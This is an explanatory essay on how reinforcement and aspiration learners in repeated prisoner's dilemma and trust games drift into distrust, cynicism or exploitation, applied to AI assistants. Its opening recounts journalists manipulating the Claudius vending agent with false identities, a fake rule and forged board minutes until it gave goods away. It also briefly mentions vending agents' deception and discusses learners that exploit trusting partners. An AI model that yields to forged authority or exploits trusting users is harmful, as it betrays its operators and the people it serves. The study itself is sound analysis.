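# When learning agents come to expect bad faith from the people they serve

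## Cooperation, bad faith, distrust and cynicism: the terms and the games

If some people lie to an agent that learns from experience, it may come to trust everyone less, including people who would have been honest with it. Economists and biologists have studied this problem for decades using small formal games, and psychologists have studied it in humans as distrust and cynicism. The problem also matters for AI assistants built on language models, which take requests from many people and often cannot check what they are told.

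In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the startup Andon Labs let a Claude agent named Claudius run a vending machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a chat program. Joanna Stern, who covered the experiment for the Journal in a report republished by To Vima, added nearly 70 journalists to the channel. Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet machine from 1962. Rob Barry cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. Its owners then installed a newer model and a second agent to supervise it, and for a while Claudius refused requests for price cuts and special orders. Then Long presented forged board minutes, and everything was free again. Anthropic's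 *Project Vend* (2025) describes much the same pattern in the company's own offices, where newer versions got better at good-faith business but staff who set out to trick them could still do so easily.

Suppose the next customer writes that she paid for a drink and found the fridge empty. She may well be telling the truth. Other people have lied to the shop several times, and Claudius has to decide how much to count those lies against her. Its strict period in the newsroom is no guide, because the strictness came with a new model and a new supervisor. Nothing in Stern's account suggests that Claudius became strict because it had been fooled.

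### Two games

Most of the formal work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet for many rounds. In each round both choose, at the same time, between cooperation (the action that benefits both if both take it) and defection (the action that gains at the other's expense). The usual payoffs are those of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s:

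| A player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
| Player defects | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that make these numbers a dilemma: T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Under the first, a player who expects a single round does better by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. The second condition ensures that players can't do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other, which here averages only 2.5 each per round.

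Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each round leads to another with probability w, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again after it. Steady cooperation is worth 3 a round. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, a weighted average of 5(1 − w) + w, or 5 − 4w. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or w is at least one half. In Axelrod's second tournament, the announced chance that a game would end at any given move was 0.00346, so w was about 0.997. Knight and colleagues got the surviving code of its 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat, the original winner, came first in about 63% of the runs, though they also found that it had benefited from this particular set of opponents.

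The trust game isolates the decision to take a chance on someone. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed it so that reputation, contracts and threats of punishment could play no part. In the rules given by *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk*, a later experiment with the same game, a trustor sends some or none of a sum of money, the trustee receives triple the amount sent, and the trustee returns some or none of it. A trustee who cares only about money keeps all of it, so a trustor who foresees this sends nothing. However, experiments around the world find intermediate levels of trust and reciprocity, even between strangers who will never meet again, according to *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*.

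The trust game measures distrust better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting however much they trust their partner, so a defection doesn't show what they expected. In the trust game, the decision to send money depends on that expectation. If the trustor sends ten dollars, the trustee receives thirty, and the trustor breaks even if the trustee returns a third of it. A trustor seeking profit should send money only if they expect the trustee to return more than a third.

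Low expectations of other players can be accurate. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) points out that trustors lost money on average in the original experiment and in many since, which suggests that something besides expected profit motivates people to send money. But Berg and his co-authors also ran a version in which players first saw how strangers had behaved in earlier games. In that version, the average trustor sent $5.36 and got back $6.46, according to the teaching site EconPort. With 28 trustors, this is weak evidence of a real difference. Still, a trustor who expected to lose money would have been right about the average in one group and wrong in the other, under the same rules.

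### Four ways to treat a partner

A strategy in the repeated dilemma is a rule that picks the next move from the history of play. Four of them serve as reference points, with definitions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner has defected once, and then defects for the rest of the game.
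- Pavlov, or win-stay lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different ones. With the payoffs above, that means repeating a move that earned 3 or 5 and changing one that earned 0 or 1.
- Always defect does just that, whatever the partner does.

The differences between the strategies show up when a player defects by mistake. The middle column below shows what happens after one such defection between two copies of the same strategy. The last column shows how each strategy does against an opponent that always defects.

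| Strategy | Two copies, after one mistaken defection | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting, 2.5 each on average | 0 once, then 1 a round |
| Grim trigger | Both end up defecting for good, 1 each | 0 once, then 1 a round |
| Pavlov | One round of mutual defection, then 3 each | 0 and 1 in turn, 0.5 on average |
| Always defect | No cooperation to lose, 1 each | 1 a round |

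Pavlov repairs the accident and then hands a determined exploiter a free win every other round. Grim trigger loses to the exploiter only once, and it also treats a slip of the finger as a life sentence. (Forgiving variants of tit-for-tat try to get the better half of each.)

### What lies behind a defection

The payoff table leaves out motives. Outside the game, the same harmful act can come from an error, a misunderstanding, self-interest or bad faith, which is dealing with someone while intending to deceive or exploit them. A learner that treats these causes alike will learn the wrong thing, because they predict different behaviour next time. A customer who typed the wrong order number will usually correct it when someone points it out. A customer who misread the refund policy will keep making the same bad request until someone explains the policy, and then stop. Self-interested people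 respond to the terms on offer, so they ask for discounts where discounts are available. Someone acting in bad faith persists after both explanation and refusal, and tries another route, as Long did with her board minutes.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that agents working with people must, among other things, distinguish mistakes from intentional deviations. They also draw on models of trust that separate beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about the partner's willingness to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes trust as involving reliance on others to be both able and willing. The distinction is useful because an error should lower an agent's estimate of someone's reliability but leave its estimate of their goodwill about the same.

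Self-interest is harder to classify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. On this view, a shopkeeper who counts on customers to look after themselves is not trusting them. But the shopkeeper has no cause to distrust them either, because a customer who haggles has told no lies.

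In practice, the evidence is often the same whatever the motive. In *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*, Husain (2026) reports that a café accused a customer of using an AI-generated photo to claim a refund on a delivery. If the café is right, the customer acted in bad faith. In *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, Hughes (2026) worries about people who meant no harm and used a chatbot to get through a claim. A claims handler who saw only the file could find AI-generated falsehoods in both cases. The motives of AI agents can be hard to judge too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that deception by its own vending agents is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness.

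### Distrust and cynicism

Distrust, as used here, is a low expectation that a particular partner will cooperate. It is more than the absence of trust. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* describes a neutral "wait and see" stance between trust and distrust, which most strangers probably deserve. D'Cruz also associates distrust with feelings such as insecurity and contempt. The definition here requires only the expectation, so it can be applied to machines without settling what they feel.

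Cynicism is a low expectation about people in general that is lower than the evidence supports and changes little with new evidence. Psychologists often define it by its content instead. *Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) defines it as the attitude that self-interest is people's main motive, which could in principle be correct. Research on politics comes closer to the definition used here. *The intergroup dynamics of political cynicism* holds that distrust alone does not make someone a cynic, and contrasts cynics with sceptics, who keep watching politicians and may change their minds.

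That suggests two tests. The first is calibration, meaning whether people cooperate about as often as the agent expects. The second is whether the agent adjusts its expectation by roughly the right amount when it sees new evidence.

Simple counting shows what the right amount might be. Take an agent that has dealt with ten people, nine of them honest, and so expects honesty 90% of the time. Five liars in a row bring it to 9 in 15, or 60%. An agent with a record of 1,000 people, 900 of them honest, falls only to 89.6% after the same five. Both falls are reasonable. Now let the next 100 customers include 95 honest ones. The agent with the short record should climb back to 104 in 115, about 90%, and if it is still at 60% something has gone wrong. (The arithmetic treats each person as a separate draw. Five journalists egging each other on in one Slack channel are worth fewer than five.)

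Distrust of one person passes both tests when it rests on that person's conduct and lifts if the conduct changes. The Discriminating Altruist, a strategy on the Stanford list, comes close to passing. It cooperates with anyone who has never defected against it and refuses to deal with anyone who has. It does not hold one player's defection against another, but it never resumes cooperation with a player who has defected.

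Extending distrust to strangers is justified only if they resemble the people who defected. Suspicious Tit for Tat, from the same list, defects first against everybody and then copies its partner. It responds to evidence within a match, but it still defects first against its thousandth partner, whatever the earlier ones did. Two of these players defect against each other forever, and neither learns that the other would have returned cooperation. Cynicism fails both tests, and it concerns people in general.

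The tests are harder to apply at a fraud desk. Suppose an insurer sends its agent only claims that other staff have flagged, and four in five are fraudulent. Expecting 20% honesty is then correct. If the agent then moves to the general claims line, where, say, 2% are fraudulent, the same expectation is off by 78 percentage points. Being wrong on the first morning does not make the agent cynical. But an agent that pools all its cases will be slow to correct this: after 1,000 flagged claims and 1,000 ordinary ones, it still expects only 59% honesty. It needs a separate count for each population. Also, if the desk's own verdicts decide which claims count as fraudulent, honest people with chatbot-written claims are recorded as fraudsters, and the agent looks perfectly calibrated while expecting too little honesty from them.

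The vending machines are a different kind of hard case, because an agent running one would be right to expect tricks. Andon Labs had seven machines and more than 500 users by August 2025, and people usually tried to fool each deployment several times a day. They acted in bad faith by the definition above, since they meant to deceive the agent, but its owners welcomed the attempts. Andon Labs grants that this may have made the deployments less realistic. What an agent learned about customers from these people would be a poor guide to customers in an ordinary shop.

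Firmness can also be mistaken for distrust. One of Andon Labs' agents sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, a loss of $49,000. If only one customer in a hundred would try that, the expected loss is still $490 per customer, so a check is worthwhile even when the agent expects 99% of people to be honest. Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for collecting payment before ordering, and a shop can ask everyone to pay first without thinking badly of any of them.

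### Where the game stops fitting

Claudius, the shopkeeper, had something like a payoff because its owners gave it one. Under the instructions Anthropic published, it started with a balance and went bankrupt if that balance fell below $0. An assistant that drafts letters has no such balance. When a user lies to it, the loss may fall on the company that runs it, on a third party or on nobody, so it is unclear who receives the sucker's payoff of 0.

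The user may also have no temptation to exploit the agent. Mirsky and colleagues note that the aims of people and agents can coincide, partly overlap or conflict. They mention cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a different model in which a human and an agent pursue a shared reward that the agent does not know at the start. In that model, a false statement by the human is bad teaching, and the sensible response is to ask for clarification. Much everyday use, such as asking an assistant for working code, looks more like this than like a prisoner's dilemma. Modelling such use as a prisoner's dilemma assumes that every user has a motive to exploit the assistant.

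The roles are unequal too. Players in the dilemma have the same moves and choose at the same time, whereas a user can leave, rephrase or start a new conversation, and an assistant seldom picks its users. The trust game is a closer match, and it applies in both directions, because the assistant takes a risk when it accepts the user's word and the user takes a risk when acting on the assistant's answer. But figures from human pairs can't be applied directly to users and assistants. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people send depends significantly on whether the counterpart is simulated.

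Reciprocity works when the same individuals meet again, and by the earlier calculation the chance of another round must be at least one half. For an assistant that sees most users once, or keeps no memory of them, the chance is well below that. Refusing to help the next user does not change how the previous one behaves. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* argues that when humans rarely meet the same person twice and compete for scarce resources, assuming self-interest becomes adaptive, and that this habitual distrust can end in cynicism. But distrust is adaptive only for an agent with something to lose, so applying this part of the argument to an assistant again requires the missing payoff.

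An agent can face the same group repeatedly even if it never deals with the same person twice. The journalists worked on Claudius in small groups, so when a trick worked for one of them, others were likely to try it. That is a good reason to carry lessons over from one customer to the next. After the board minutes, the useful lesson would have been to check documents with the owners, which would not have disadvantaged the woman with the missing drink.

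## How aspiration learners change their stance after a defection

An aspiration learner's response to defection changes as experience alters the rule it plays by, whereas tit-for-tat responds to every defection in the same way. The learner compares each payoff with a benchmark called its aspiration level. It tends to repeat a move that beat the benchmark and to drop one that fell short. In most versions, the benchmark also drifts towards the learner's recent payoffs, a process called habituation.

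*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike's animal experiments at the end of the nineteenth century. Thorndike's "law of effect" held that animals repeat actions that satisfied them and avoid those that did not. Bush and Mosteller turned this into a statistical model in 1955, and researchers have applied versions of it to the prisoner's dilemma since the 1960s.

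An aspiration learner stores only a probability of cooperating and a benchmark for how good a payoff has to be. Distrust is an expectation about a partner, and the learner forms no such expectation, so strictly speaking it can't distrust anyone. It can still act as if it distrusts its partner, and its lowered benchmark can keep it defecting after the partner has changed.

### The Bush-Mosteller model

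Masuda and Nakamura (2018), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, give a version that is short enough to run by hand. After each round the learner takes its payoff r and its current aspiration level A, and computes a stimulus:

s = tanh[β(r − A)]

The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. The learner is called "satisfied" only in the sense that its payoff exceeds its aspiration, which makes the stimulus s positive, and "dissatisfied" only in the sense that its payoff falls below it, which makes s negative. The parameter β sets how strongly the learner responds. A payoff one point above the aspiration gives a stimulus of 0.995 when β = 3 and about 0.2 when β = 0.2.

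The stimulus then changes p, the probability of cooperating in the next round. There are four cases:

| Last move | Satisfied (s ≥ 0) | Dissatisfied (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| Defected | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

In the left column, the learner becomes more likely to repeat its move, and in the right column it becomes more likely to switch. In the bottom right cell, s is negative, so subtracting it raises the chance of cooperating. The factors p and 1 − p keep the result between 0 and 1.

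Finally, the aspiration moves towards the latest payoff:

A′ = (1 − h)A + hr

Here h is the speed of habituation. At h = 0 the aspiration never moves, at h = 1 it equals the last payoff, and at h = 0.3 it moves 30% of the way to the last payoff each round. Masuda and Nakamura start the learner at p = 0.5 and at an aspiration of 2.25, the average of the four payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They also have it occasionally make the opposite move to the one it intended. The learner uses one aspiration for both actions, whereas Q-learning keeps a separate running value for each.

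### Four rounds with a steady defector

In this example, β = 3 and the partner always defects, so cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. The learner happens to cooperate first, then makes the likelier move in each later round. The table compares learners with fast and slow habituation over the same four moves.

| Round | Move and payoff | Aspiration, h = 0.3 | Chance of cooperating next | Aspiration, h = 0.05 | Chance of cooperating next |
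|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates, 0 | 2.25 | under 0.001% | 2.25 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | Defects, 1 | 1.58 | 94% | 2.14 | 99.8% |
| 3 | Cooperates, 0 | 1.40 | 0.04% | 2.08 | under 0.001% |
| 4 | Defects, 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 1.98 | 99.4% |

In round 1 the learner's payoff of 0 is 2.25 below its aspiration. The stimulus is tanh(−6.75), or almost exactly −1, so the learner becomes very unlikely to cooperate again in the next round. In round 2 it defects and gets 1, which is still below its aspiration, so it goes back to cooperating and the partner exploits it a second time.

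The two learners diverge in round 4. With h = 0.3, the aspiration has fallen to 0.7 × 1.40 = 0.98, just below the payoff of 1 from mutual defection, so the learner is satisfied and keeps defecting. With h = 0.05, the aspiration is still 1.98, so a payoff of 1 falls short and the learner tries cooperation yet again in round 5.

No strategy earns more than 1 point a round against a partner who always defects, so the fast learner is right to resign itself to that, and the slow learner loses points by persisting. If the slow learner kept alternating, its aspiration would not be below 1 in a defecting round until round 26, by which time the partner would have exploited it 13 times. It would have earned 13 points over those 26 rounds, compared with the fast learner's 24. The slow learner still resigns itself eventually, but the actual round varies because its dissatisfaction is mild near the end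 and chance decides more of its moves.

This becomes a problem if the partner reforms, because the fast learner has almost stopped trying cooperation. Its chance of cooperating was 0.04% after round 4 and hardly changes after that. As the aspiration rises slowly towards 1, the surplus over it shrinks to nothing, which leaves no stimulus to drive learning. In later rounds the calculated chance settles near 0.035%, or one deliberate attempt in about 2,900 rounds. A learner that slips in 2% of rounds will cooperate far more often by accident than on purpose.

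### Where the benchmark sits

What happened in those four rounds is easier to see with the aspiration held still. Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, list five types of learner that respond as strongly as possible and never habituate. With the payoffs used so far they are:

| Fixed aspiration | Satisfactory payoffs | Resulting play |
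|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | All | Repeats its first move forever |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1, 3 and 5 | Gives up cooperating after a 0, and never gives up defecting |
| Between 1 and 3 | 3 and 5 | Pavlov |
| Between 3 and 5 | 5 only | Stays put only while exploiting someone |
| Above 5 | None | Switches every round |

The second row is the grim trigger strategy for a player who starts by cooperating. So the learner with h = 0.3 began as Pavlov, and being exploited in two rounds turned it into grim trigger.

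Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, describe why learners in the third row can stay cooperative. Suppose both players' aspirations are near the payoff for mutual cooperation, and one of them tries defecting. It does well, so it becomes inclined to defect again. Its partner did badly by cooperating, so it becomes inclined to defect too. Then both defect, both are disappointed, and both return to cooperating. To an observer, the partner seems to be carrying out a threat to punish defection, but neither player has made a threat or worked out what the other will do.

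*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) addresses which row people belong in, starting from a pattern in laboratory experiments. People in repeated group dilemmas often show conditional cooperation, meaning they cooperate more when more of the others cooperated last time. In some experiments on networks, this holds only for players who cooperated in the previous round, while those who defected ignore what their neighbours did. This version is called "moody" conditional cooperation.

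In the simulation, 100 learners on a grid each played the dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds and had to make the same move towards all four. Aspirations were fixed, and players made a move by mistake in a fifth of all rounds. Each player saw only its own average payoff, not its neighbours' moves. Moody conditional cooperation appeared when the aspiration lay between 0 and 1 and the response was not too weak, but not with the Pavlov-like aspirations between 1 and 3.

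This follows from the payoffs, which average 3f for a cooperator and 1 + 4f for a defector when a fraction f of the neighbours cooperate. At an aspiration of 0.5, a cooperator is dissatisfied if no neighbour cooperated, mildly satisfied if one did, and more satisfied with each further one. A defector gets at least 1, so it is satisfied whatever the neighbours do. At an aspiration of 2, however, a defector surrounded by defectors is dissatisfied and switches to cooperating. When no neighbour has cooperated, players with this higher aspiration cooperate more after defecting than after cooperating, which is the reverse of what people did.

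This evidence shows little more than the shape of the behaviour, because Ezaki and colleagues compared simulated slopes with the patterns in published experiments and did not fit the model to individual people's choices. Another learning model, by Cimini and Sánchez, produces moody cooperation from a Pavlov-like rule. Ezaki and colleagues object that the moody pattern is built into that model, since any outcome in which cooperation survives implies it. They also found that grim trigger with random errors but no learning does not reproduce the pattern, so the gradual adjustment of p matters too.

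They speculate that the low aspiration protects people from steady defectors, which Pavlov fails to do. In repeated public goods experiments, between 2.5% and 33% of participants never contribute, and people may have evolved to guard against them. However, players who have already started defecting are the most at risk of missing a change in other people's conduct, and this happens without their holding any belief about other people.

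### Getting out of mutual defection

Learners with a fixed low aspiration have very little chance of returning to cooperation after a defection. Izquierdo and colleagues studied two such learners with an aspiration of 0.5 and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. When both started with a 90% chance of cooperating and made no errors, about 70% of runs settled into mutual cooperation and about 30% into mutual defection. When the players made occasional mistakes, the simulations moved to mutual defection in the long run, although cooperation had been the more likely outcome at the start.

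A single mistake pushes both players towards defection, whether they have been cooperating or defecting. Near mutual cooperation, a mistaken defection earns the defector 4 and its victim 0, so both lean towards defecting, and once they both defect, the payoff of 1 is enough to satisfy them. Near mutual defection, a mistaken cooperation earns 0 for the player who made it and 4 for the other, which reinforces defection in both. Only mistaken cooperation by both players in the same round helps, and if each player independently slips in 1% of rounds, that happens in one round in 10,000.

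Habituation changes this, because an exploiter's aspiration rises. Suppose two learners with h = 0.3 are stuck in mutual defection with aspirations just below 1, and player 1 cooperates by mistake:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Aspirations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake, 0 | Defects, 5 | 0.70 and 2.20 |
| 2 | Defects, 1 | Defects, 1 | 0.79 and 1.84 |
| 3 | Defects, 5 | Cooperates, 0 | 2.05 and 1.29 |
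| 4 | Defects, 1 | Defects, 1 | 1.74 and 1.20 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 3 | Cooperates, 3 | Both rising towards 3 |

After its windfall in round 1, player 2 is no longer satisfied with the old payoff of 1, so it experiments in round 3. This gives player 1 a windfall too, and by round 4 neither player is satisfied with 1. With β = 3, player 2's final switch to cooperation has a probability of about 70%, and the other steps are nearly certain.

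Tanabe and Masuda give the condition for this escape as (P − S)/(T − P) < (1 − h)². With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the left side is one quarter, so h must be below one half. The condition keeps player 2's aspiration above 1 after it is exploited in round 3. At h = 0.6 that aspiration would be 0.78, so mutual defection would satisfy player 2 again and the two players would keep taking turns being exploited. The limit on h depends heavily on the payoffs. In most of their simulations, mutual cooperation paid 4 and mutual defection 2, so h had to be below about 0.18.

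Tanabe and Masuda found that two learners with aspirations below P never leave mutual defection unless one of them makes an error. The steady defector in the earlier example never makes one, so the learner facing it keeps defecting, as it should. But a learner stuck in mutual defection with a partner who would cooperate if prompted can discover this only through an error.

### Does habituation help cooperation or wreck it?

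Two well-known results on aspiration learners seem to contradict each other. Both come from studies that let aspirations follow experience in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998), Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues proved that two such learners will cooperate most of the time in the long run if their aspirations adjust slowly enough and receive small random shocks that are rare enough. In *Learning dynamics in social dilemmas* (2002), Macy and Flache reported that habituation "destabilizes cooperation and stabilizes defection".

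The Karandikar and Macy-Flache models treat the response to a payoff differently. In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, a player switches only if its payoff fell below its aspiration, and then with a probability that depends on the shortfall. A satisfied player repeats its move. Izquierdo and colleagues call this bias towards the latest action "inertia", and point out that theorems which assume it don't apply to the Macy-Flache model, which lacks it. In that model, a satisfied cooperator becomes somewhat more likely to cooperate but may well defect in the next round.

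The Macy-Flache stimulus is ℓ(r − A) divided by the larger of T − A and A − S, where ℓ is a learning rate of at most 1. The division keeps the stimulus small in most rounds. With ℓ = 0.5, an aspiration of 2.25 and a 50% chance of cooperating, one round of mutual cooperation raises that chance to 57%. In the Masuda-Nakamura model with β = 3, the same round raises it to 99%.

With habituation at h = 0.3, the small steps become a serious handicap. Each round of mutual cooperation moves the aspiration closer to 3, so the next one is less satisfying. Even if the pair cooperated without a break, each player's chance of cooperating would level off at about 69%, because the satisfaction would run out before the habit formed. Two players at 69% both cooperate in fewer than half of all rounds, so the unbroken run wouldn't last. With β = 3, the chance passes 99.9% in two rounds, well before the aspiration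 catches up. Dissatisfaction with mutual defection fades in the same way, so a learner that responds weakly may get used to the bad payoff before it changes its behavior.

Masuda and Nakamura ran both models with the same payoffs and found that the Macy-Flache learners cooperated much less, whatever the learning rate. In Masuda and Nakamura's own model, cooperation was common when β was above roughly 2.7 and h was low to moderate. It developed within 100 rounds and persisted, with some loss, even when players made mistakes in a tenth of all rounds. They suggest that nearly deterministic responses allow cooperation to develop.

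Slow learning delays cooperation even without habituation. Izquierdo and colleagues fixed the aspiration at 2, a Pavlov-like level, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and no errors. In theory, such a pair is certain to end in mutual cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.5, the pair had almost reached that point after 512 rounds. With a rate of one sixteenth, the players were still cooperating only about 37% of the time after more than two million rounds.

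How quickly learners adjust their aspirations also affects whether they cooperate. *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998) analysed learners that always repeat a satisfactory move and always change an unsatisfactory one. Masuda and Nakamura summarise two of its cases. A learner called YESTERDAY uses its last payoff as its aspiration (h = 1) and has difficulty sustaining cooperation. A learner called FARAWAY adjusts its aspiration extremely slowly, and two FARAWAY learners cooperate provided the temptation payoff is not too large.

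One mistaken defection permanently disrupts cooperation between two YESTERDAY players. Both have been cooperating, with aspirations of 3, when one defects and gets 5, leaving the other with 0. The victim switches to defection, so both get 1 in the next round. The offender compares this with its previous 5 and returns to cooperation. The victim's aspiration has fallen from 3 to its last payoff, 0, so it is satisfied with 1 and keeps defecting. The offender therefore cooperates alone and gets 0, after which the roles reverse, and the cycle repeats forever. Each player then averages 1.75 a round, down from 3.

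FARAWAY avoids this because one bad round hardly moves its aspiration. The proviso about the temptation payoff is needed because a mistaken defector first gets T, which raises its aspiration, and then P, which lowers it. If T exceeds R by more than R exceeds P, the rise is larger than the fall, and the player returns to mutual cooperation with an aspiration above R and finds it disappointing. Slow learners therefore avoid this disappointment roughly when T + P < 2R. With the tournament payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the two sides are equal. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, derives the same inequality as the condition for Pavlov to be stable when everyone plays it. Cho and Matsui (2005), in *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, similarly conclude that learners whose aspiration is the average of all their past payoffs cooperate in the limit if and only if defecting against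 a cooperator gains only a modest amount.

Macy and Flache's conclusion about habituation holds for the learners they simulated, but not for learners in general. Learners that respond strongly and lower their standards slowly can cooperate with their own kind and recover from accidents, but those that respond weakly or reset their standards after every round can't be relied on to do either. Adjusting too slowly can also prevent cooperation. In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, the starting aspiration of learners with h below about 0.03 still affected their play after 1,000 rounds. They played like Pavlov and cooperated if it was between 1 and 3, but rarely cooperated otherwise. Starting with a high aspiration and lowering it slowly is a natural remedy for some of these problems, and the computer scientist Jacob Crandall has built algorithms for repeated games that do this.

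### What the learner does to generous partners

These results on cooperation all come from pairs of similar learners, but Masuda and Nakamura also matched their learner, with h = 0.3, β = 3 and slips in 2% of rounds, against partners that never learn. Against a steady defector, it earned about 1 a round, the most any player can earn against one. Against tit-for-tat, it cooperated about half the time and earned about 2.5 a round, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating steadily. Against generous tit-for-tat, which here forgives a defection with probability one third, it cooperated most of the time.

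Against partners who always cooperate, the learner averaged more than 4.5 points per round. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 3, so the learner must have defected in more than three quarters of the rounds, leaving its partner with an average of less than about 0.75.

The learner comes to exploit a partner who never retaliates, but it does so without any plan. It may cooperate for some time, satisfied with a payoff of 3, until it defects once by accident and gets 5. That exceeds its aspiration, so it defects again, and its aspiration starts rising towards 5. If it later cooperates by accident, the payoff of 3 is now below its aspiration, so it goes back to defecting. Only retaliation could make defection unsatisfactory. The same mechanism that makes the learner so good at resisting a determined exploiter also leads it to exploit any partner who lets it.

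Masuda and Nakamura count the learners' exploitation of unconditional cooperators as a strength, because they are interested in evolution. Tit-for-tat players can't tell unconditional cooperators from other tit-for-tat players, so unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. A strategy that exploits them first keeps their numbers down. In two typical runs, learners that began as about 1% of a population of about 2,600 came to dominate it. In an agent meant to serve people, the same behaviour would be a failure, because the most trusting users would get the worst treatment while the agent's own score looked excellent. Posch and colleagues concluded from their own analysis that rules based only on a player's own payoff cannot suffice in a large variety of social interactions.

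The simulations also leave out any carryover from one partner to the next, which matters for an agent with many partners. Tanabe and Masuda reset the learner's aspiration and its chance of cooperating whenever it meets someone new, but the model doesn't require this. Without the reset, the learner that the steady defector exploited twice would meet a stranger with an aspiration of 0.98 and a near-zero chance of cooperating.

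If the stranger is a fresh learner of the same kind, the damage is probably brief. The stranger cooperates in the first or second round, the newcomer earns 5 and is no longer satisfied with 1, and the two are likely to be cooperating by round 3 or 4. The damage is worse if the stranger plays tit-for-tat. The newcomer's opening defection then starts a cycle in which it earns 5, 1 and 0, for an average of 2, and the cycle never ends unless a player makes an error. A learner that had not met the defector would have had an even chance of opening with cooperation and earning 3 a round from the start. If the stranger always cooperates, the newcomer exploits it from the first round and almost certainly never stops.

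Repair also depends on the same two players meeting again. Bendor and colleagues contrast their model with one in which players draw a new partner from a large population each time. In that model, one player's defection has no appreciable effect on everyone else's payoffs, so nobody reacts in a way that removes the defector's gain. The defector therefore isn't soon disappointed and doesn't return to cooperating, as happens when the same two players keep meeting.

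## How reward-maximising learners slide into defection, and how training can prevent it

Aspiration learners judge every payoff against one benchmark. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, instead keeps a separate estimate of what each move is worth in each situation, and usually makes the move with the higher estimate. In the repeated dilemma, the situation is normally the pair of moves from the previous round. After every round the learner corrects one estimate:

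Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the move, r the payoff and s′ the situation that results. max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in s′. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. Suppose both players cooperated last round, the learner's estimate for cooperating is 6, and both cooperate again for a payoff of 3. With γ = 0.6, the payoff plus the discounted estimate is 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for cooperating rises to 6.06.

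These estimates resemble distrust more closely than an aspiration level does. A low value for cooperating after a defection is in effect a forecast that cooperating will go badly, and it can become outdated. The learner can correct it only by cooperating, so most versions add exploration, in which the learner ignores its estimates when picking a move in a small share of rounds, ε.

### Two learners without memory

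The slide into defection is easiest to follow in learners that ignore the previous round and keep one estimate for each move. The term for future reward is then the same for both moves, so only their immediate payoffs can make one estimate higher than the other.

Suppose both learners begin by choosing at random. With the tournament payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3 or 0 equally often, an average of 1.5, while defecting earns 5 or 1, an average of 3. Apart from the future-reward term, which is the same for both actions, each learner's estimates settle near these averages, so both start to defect.

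Mutual defection gives a reward of only 1, so the learner's estimate for defecting sinks from 3 towards 1. When it falls below 1.5, the estimate for cooperating, the learner tries cooperating again. If its partner is still defecting, the learner gets 0, and with α = 0.1 its estimate for cooperating drops by a tenth, to 1.35. Four such trials bring that estimate below 1, while the estimate for defecting stays above 1 under steady mutual defection. From then on the learner cooperates only when it explores, and it usually gets another 0.

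The early averages were correct for a partner who always chooses by coin toss. But the partner is learning too, and its estimate for cooperating falls every time it cooperates and gets 0. Each learner treats its partner as part of a fixed environment, so its update doesn't connect its defection now with its partner's defection fifty rounds later.

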